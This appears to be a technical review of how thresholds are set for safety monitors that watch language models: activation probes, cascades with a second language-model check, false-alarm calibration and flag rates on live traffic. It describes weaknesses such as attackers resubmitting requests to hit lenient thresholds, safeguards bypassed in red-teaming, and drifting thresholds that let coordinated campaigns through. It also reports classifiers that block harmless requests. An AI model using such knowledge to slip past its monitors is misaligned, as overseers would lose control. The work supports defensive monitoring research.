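Kramár and colleagues did not start from a target false-alarm rate for their Gemini probes. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates on validation data, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on everyday prompts and 5 for missed attacks. False alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions had a weight of only 2, and the validation data contained none of these. The rule therefore came down to minimising

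50 × false-alarm rate + 5 × miss rate.

Under this rule, lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as it catches at least ten more percentage points of attacks for each extra percentage point of false alarms. The resulting false-alarm rate depends on the attacks in the validation set as well as on the normal prompts. On everyday test prompts, it ranged from 0.1% to 1.9% across the probes and was 0.7% for the selected probe.

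The choice of weights also matters a lot. Kramár and colleagues first gave missed attacks a weight of 1, then raised it to 5 because the probes were missing too many. For the selected probe, this raised the false alarm rate on everyday prompts from 0.2% to 0.7% and lowered the share of short attacks it missed from 17% to 9%.

The validation set had 8,283 everyday prompts, which is enough to certify a 0.1% rate with 95% confidence. That takes 2,995 prompts, or about 7,600 after correcting for picking the best of 100 training runs on the same data. But the guarantee would hold only for prompts like those in the validation set, which included no coding requests. The everyday test prompts were all about coding, so that the test would involve a distribution shift.

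### Very long inputs and security questions

Input length caused a larger shift. Kramár and colleagues padded harmless coding requests with code repositories until the requests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and did the same with attacks. All the thresholds in the table came from short prompts.

| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, very long prompts | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, very long |
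|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 14% | 99% |
| Highest running average | 1.01% | 13.6% | 11% | 2% |
| Highest single tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 10% | 0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten tokens (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 9% | 3% |

The first three probes perform almost the same on short prompts. On long prompts, averaging the token scores hides nearly every attack, while taking the highest scores flags most harmless inputs. The selected probe avoids both problems, but Kramár and colleagues picked it after seeing the test results, so its figures may slightly overstate its performance.

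The selected probe still raised false alarms on 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions and 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. The second figure is imprecise because the reported percentages imply a test set of only 61 conversations. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found a worse version of this problem. Its probes rarely raised false alarms on one set of harmless requests, but with thresholds set on other data, they blocked most harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones.

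### Passing uncertain cases to a second check

Kramár and colleagues' cascade of a probe and a language model has two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one on the probe pass, prompts that score above the upper one raise an alarm, and the language model classifies those in between.

To choose the two thresholds, they sorted the validation prompts by probe score and started by sending all of them to the language model. They then reassigned prompts to the probe from both ends of the ranking, always where avoiding a language model call added the least error. Error was lowest when about 8% of prompts went to the language model according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. One setting made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but the error bars are wide.

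Switching at random between two pairs of thresholds would let an operator hit an exact budget, but Kramár and colleagues warn that an attacker could resubmit a request until it was checked against the more lenient pair. The same objection applies to randomised p-values.

To get a false-alarm guarantee for a two-stage cascade, an operator has to calibrate it as a whole by running every calibration case through the full cascade. If the second stage returns a score, the operator can rank the final scores as usual, placing cases that never reach the second stage at the bottom. If it returns only yes or no, there is no final threshold to adjust, and the operator can only count the false alarms and put an upper bound on their rate.

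McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) propose a different routing rule in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes read activations from Llama 3.3 70B to find conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected 43% of these conversations and the best language-model monitor detected 55%. They conclude that neither should act alone if false alarms affect users, but that a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40% could be reasonable when an alarm only triggers further analysis.

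Their cascade sends a fixed share of cases, k%, to a language model and averages its score with the probe's. It selects the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, on the theory that the probe is least certain about them. This rule needs a record of recent scores but no labels, and k sets the cost of running the language model.

The rule worked in McKenzie and colleagues' tests because half of the cases were high-stakes, so the median score fell roughly where the two classes met. If only one case in a thousand were an anomaly, the median would lie in the middle of normal traffic. With k = 10, the language model would then check conversations between the 45th and 55th percentiles and probably find almost no anomalies. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this rule in deployment. When anomalies are rare, it makes more sense to send the highest-scoring conversations to the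 second check.

They also tested how much a few labelled examples from deployment would help. They trained probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples, then continued training on 32 real ones, half of them high-stakes. This noticeably improved the average AUROC but did not help set a threshold. If the developer had instead saved the 16 low-stakes examples for calibration, the lowest limit they could have certified for the false-alarm rate would have been 17%.

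### Flag rates on live traffic

The most detailed production figures come from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). It describes a cascade that looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every token. If the score passes a threshold, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

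In December 2025, they ran this system on production traffic in shadow mode, which normally means scoring requests without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%.

A flag rate counts real detections as well as false alarms, but it still limits the false-alarm rate. If q is the share of all traffic flagged, π the share that is anomalous and D the detection rate, then

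false-alarm rate = (q − πD)/(1 − π) ≤ q/(1 − π).

If harmful requests made up less than 1% of traffic, the system's false-alarm rate was at most 0.051%. Certifying a false-alarm rate of 0.05% from a calibration set would take about 6,000 trusted cases. The bound applies to that month's traffic as a whole, so the rate could have been much higher for some users. In a separate offline test, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, but Cunningham and colleagues give no figure.

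They don't explain how they set the final system's thresholds. For three earlier systems, which used text classifiers, they aimed to refuse 0.1% of WildChat prompts. These systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036% of production traffic. Thresholds set on real users' prompts therefore led to fewer refusals than intended in these cases, whereas the curated prompts tested by Tehabsim and colleagues led to far too many false alarms. The third system was itself a cascade, so its first stage may explain part of the difference. Its developers set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which requires examples of attacks.

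Small samples of traffic give much rougher figures. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's original text-based system increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 sampled conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

Later announcements mostly give relative changes. Anthropic says its Claude Fable 5 classifiers have a deliberate "safety margin", meaning they block some harmless requests to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reported that after an update, biology questions triggered a switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. It doesn't give the original rate, so this could mean a fall from 1% to 0.15% or from 0.1% to 0.015%.

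OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes activation classifiers that pause a response while a second system checks whether it is harmful. OpenAI tunes them separately for each model because activation patterns differ. The full monitoring system caught 94.8% of biology cases and 80.6% of cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult evaluation. The card gives no thresholds, false-alarm rates or share of responses paused, so readers cannot tell how many harmless responses the system interrupted.

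Detection rates on known cases are also weak evidence of how well a monitor will catch attacks nobody has seen. The UK's AI Security Institute found ways around OpenAI's cybersecurity safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours, although its testers had more information than a real attacker would. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

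### Setting the threshold by review budget

Based on the production figures, a team could also set a threshold by deciding how many alarms it can handle and taking the matching quantile of scores on unlabelled live traffic. Security products already use alarm budgets. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a detector of suspicious searches in company directories, with one setting that catches as many attacks as possible while averaging less than one false alarm per customer per day.

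Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and its reviewers can read 200. The operator sets the threshold at the 200th-highest score from the previous day, so about 0.02% of conversations raise an alarm. If conversations are independent and traffic stays the same, there will be 200 alarms the next day, give or take about 40. The operator needs no trusted examples to set this threshold and can reset it after a model update using one day of new traffic.

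This rule controls the total number of alarms. By the formula above, the false-alarm rate is at most slightly over 0.02% if anomalies are rare, but could be up to twice that if half of all traffic were anomalous. A fixed budget also limits detection. With 1,000 anomalies a day, reviewers will miss at least 800 on average, however good the score is.

A sudden increase in anomalies shows why the threshold shouldn't follow traffic too closely. Suppose that normal scores are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, and that the threshold is 3.54 above their mean. Anomalous scores also average 3.54 above that mean, so the monitor catches half of them. Then a coordinated campaign adds 2,000 anomalies a day.

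| | Threshold stays fixed | Threshold keeps updating |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3.54 | 4.82 |
| Alarms per day | About 1,200 | 200 |
| Share of anomalies detected | 50% | 10% |

With the fixed threshold, the jump in alarms reveals the campaign, even though the reviewers can't read them all. With the updating threshold, the number of alarms stays the same. Human reviewers would probably notice that nearly every alarm was now real, but an automated response might block 200 conversations a day and let 1,800 through. Shire and Kim found the same loss of detection in their tests when the share of harmful prompts rose. A threshold that updates once a day would reveal a sudden campaign on its first day, but could miss one that grew slowly.

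The operator can avoid this by reviewing the 200 highest scores each day and counting how many conversations pass an older, fixed threshold. The operator can also use the reviews to improve the threshold by removing confirmed anomalies from the calibration set, as Bashari and colleagues did. For a target of 0.02% and a million conversations, their theorem allows up to 200 checks, which matches the daily budget. If the reviewers label these conversations correctly and normal traffic stays the same, the operator gets a marginal guarantee on the false-alarm rate itself. The number of alarms can then rise above 200 when anomalies become more common.

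An operator who reviews only the top scores can't tell how many anomalies score below the threshold. The operator could use 20 of the 200 daily reviews to check conversations chosen at random from the rest, which would cover 7,300 conversations in a year. If the monitor misses ten anomalies a day, the reviewers would have about a 7% chance of finding even one in that year. If they found none, the monitor could still be missing up to about 410 anomalies a day, at 95% confidence.
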